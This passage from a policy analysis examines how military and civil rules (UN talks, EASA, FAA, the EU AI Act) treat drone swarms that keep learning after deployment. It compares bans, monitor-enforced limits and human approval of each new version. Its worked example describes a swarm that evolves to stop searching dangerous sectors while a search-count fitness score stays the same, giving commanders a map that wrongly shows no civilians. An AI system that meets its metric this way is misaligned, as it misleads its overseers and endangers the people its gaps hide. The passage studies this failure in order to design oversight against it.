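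In working papers for the United Nations talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, China listed "evolution" among the features of the autonomous weapons that most concern it, meaning that a device learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. This is closer to embodied evolution than anything in the American directive. However, the list also includes being impossible to stop once started. Critics usually read the papers as covering only weapons that have all the listed features, which would exclude an evolving swarm with a working stop command.

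The Geneva talks take place under a treaty on conventional weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), delegations still disagreed sharply about the draft text in March 2026. Several wanted binding language that would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. Such a requirement could restrict learning even if learning isn't mentioned in the text, because a commander who doesn't know how the swarm now behaves has little basis for judging whether to use it.

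The government experts conducting the talks have had a mandate since 2024 to develop recommendations for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. It is unclear whether any resulting rules will treat a weapon that learns in the field differently from one that receives updates.

### Civil aviation approves frozen software

For now, aviation regulators take a simpler approach and deal only with models that have stopped learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers only offline learning, with the model frozen at the time of approval. It gives companies no way to show that online learning is safe, though the agency doesn't claim that it could never be.

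The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It treats "learned" AI, which has finished learning before it enters service, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation, as different assurance problems. An airline could still benefit from experience under this approach. Its supplier would collect data from flights, train a new version and seek approval for it. Ukrainian drone software improves in roughly the same way, but without a regulator.

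These guidelines would not bind military swarms or many of the civilian swarms that public authorities operate. The main EU aviation regulation excludes military, police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights by public authorities, unless a member state chooses to include some of them. A swarm that searches for earthquake survivors, a standard example in arguments for learning in the field, might therefore fly under national rules.

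### Changes approved in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) deals with continued learning more directly. Providers of high-risk systems, such as certain safety components, must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification" they have to do it again. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications when two conditions hold:

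- The provider determined the changes in advance, at the time of the first assessment.
- The technical documentation describes them, along with the technical measures that keep the system within the requirements.

A provider can't list every genome that a swarm might evolve, but it could describe the range of permitted speeds, the behaviour that evolution may alter and the monitor that enforces the limits. Changes described as "the robots may load whatever controller scores best" are much less likely to count as determined in advance, because an assessor could learn nothing from that description about how the robots would behave.

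The Act also requires developers of learning systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later learning. A search swarm could easily develop one. If the drones find two vehicles in the west by chance and learn to search there more often, they will probably find more vehicles there, which seems to confirm that the west is the better place to search.

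The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies mostly indirectly to civil drones under EU aviation law, because the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new aviation rules. Still, it is the clearest example in these rules of a legislator trying to approve a process of change instead of a finished product, and a military could copy the idea without being subject to the Act.

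### Three policies and one damaged swarm

Governments could ban learning in the field, allow it within limits approved beforehand, or treat every learned change as a new version that somebody must approve. To see where these policies differ, suppose 30 unarmed surveillance drones watch an area divided into 30 sectors. A drone needs ten minutes to search one sector, so the swarm can search every sector every ten minutes. The swarm then loses ten drones over the six easternmost sectors.

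If the other 20 share the sectors evenly, the time between searches rises to 15 minutes:

```
minutes between searches = 10 × sectors searched / drones left
                         = 10 × 30 / 20 = 15
```

Suppose the swarm relearns its search pattern through embodied evolution. Genomes that send drones east tend to disappear, because a drone that has crashed can't pass on its genome. The surviving drones may therefore end up searching only the 24 western sectors, every 12 minutes. The old and new patterns both complete 120 searches an hour, so a fitness function that counts searches would score them the same, and an operator who tracked losses would see them fall. But because no drone searches the east, the map would show no civilians there even if some were present, and a commander relying on it might order a strike.

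The existing rules would do little to prevent this:

| Rule | Does it apply to this swarm? | What it requires after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, because the drones are unarmed | Nothing, though the Pentagon's guidebook recommends following its principles |
| Political Declaration | Yes, if the state has endorsed it | The state should check that critical safety features still work |
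| Article 36 | Disputed, since the drones may not count as a weapon or a means of warfare | A new legal review, if lawyers consider the changed swarm new |
| EU AI Act | No, because the use is military | Nothing, though a high-risk civil system would need a new assessment if the change were substantial and not planned in advance |

If the swarm passed targets directly to armed drones, the answer in the first row might change. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that cue potential targets to operators, and the software that links sensors to strikes would itself be a weapon system under the view in the CSIS paper.

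Under a ban on learning, the 20 drones would keep their tested controller. If its designers had foreseen losses, a fixed rule could divide the sectors again, and the swarm would search each one every 15 minutes. The ban would then have almost no downside. If the designers hadn't foreseen losses, ten sectors might go unsearched until an operator stepped in. The fixed rule would also keep sending drones into whatever destroyed the first ten, and an enemy could exploit that predictability.

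Supporters of a ban can reply that investigators would at least know which software had been running. A ban also avoids having to decide which changes matter, but it needs a definition of learning. A drone that updates its estimate of the wind changes a stored value in response to experience, and few people would want to forbid that. A workable ban would probably cover changes to the controller but let the swarm switch between finished controllers, like those in Bossens and Tarapore's maps.

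**Learning within limits.** Designers would state beforehand what the swarm may change, such as the order in which it searches the sectors, and which conditions must always hold. They might require a search of every sector at least every 20 minutes. The pattern that ignored the east would break this limit within 20 minutes, and a monitor could then restore the fixed pattern. The same pattern would have met a limit of at least 100 searches an hour, although that limit sounds just as reasonable.

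This policy relies heavily on choosing the right limits before anyone knows what will go wrong, and it needs a plan for when the swarm cannot meet them. If 15 drones are left, dividing the work evenly just keeps the gap between searches to 20 minutes, but with 14 the gap is more than 21 minutes whatever the swarm learns. The designers have to decide whether the swarm should then give up some sectors, call for help or return. Someone also has to keep track of when a drone last searched each sector, which is difficult if the jamming that disrupted the swarm also blocks its reports.

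If every change were treated as a new version, the drones could propose a new pattern but not adopt it. They would send it to a control station, where engineers would simulate it and a commander would approve or reject it. The main advantage of this policy is that a person looking at a map of the planned routes would notice six empty sectors within seconds, even if no one had set a limit that covered them. The policy is also close to existing practice, in which engineers train and release each update.

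Requiring the station's approval fails when the swarm has no contact with the station, which is when its owner would most like it to adapt. Approval also takes time. If it took two hours, the drones would have to keep using the old pattern, and the enemy might have moved before the new one arrived. The policy also works only if the swarm sends proposals infrequently, because nobody could examine 6,000 controllers an hour. Automating the approval on board would turn the policy into learning within limits, since a program can check only the requirements that someone has given it.

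A military can set different policies for different parts of a swarm's software. Learning within limits seems reasonable for the search pattern, provided each sector has a limit and the display shows which sectors no drone has searched recently. A bad change would then leave a visible gap for some minutes. The software that recognises vehicles and people should have stricter rules, because nobody can specify in advance which changes to its weights are acceptable, and a mistake could lead to someone's death before any monitor reported it. Each new version should have to pass its own tests and receive a person's approval, even if the drones must fly with the old one in the meantime.
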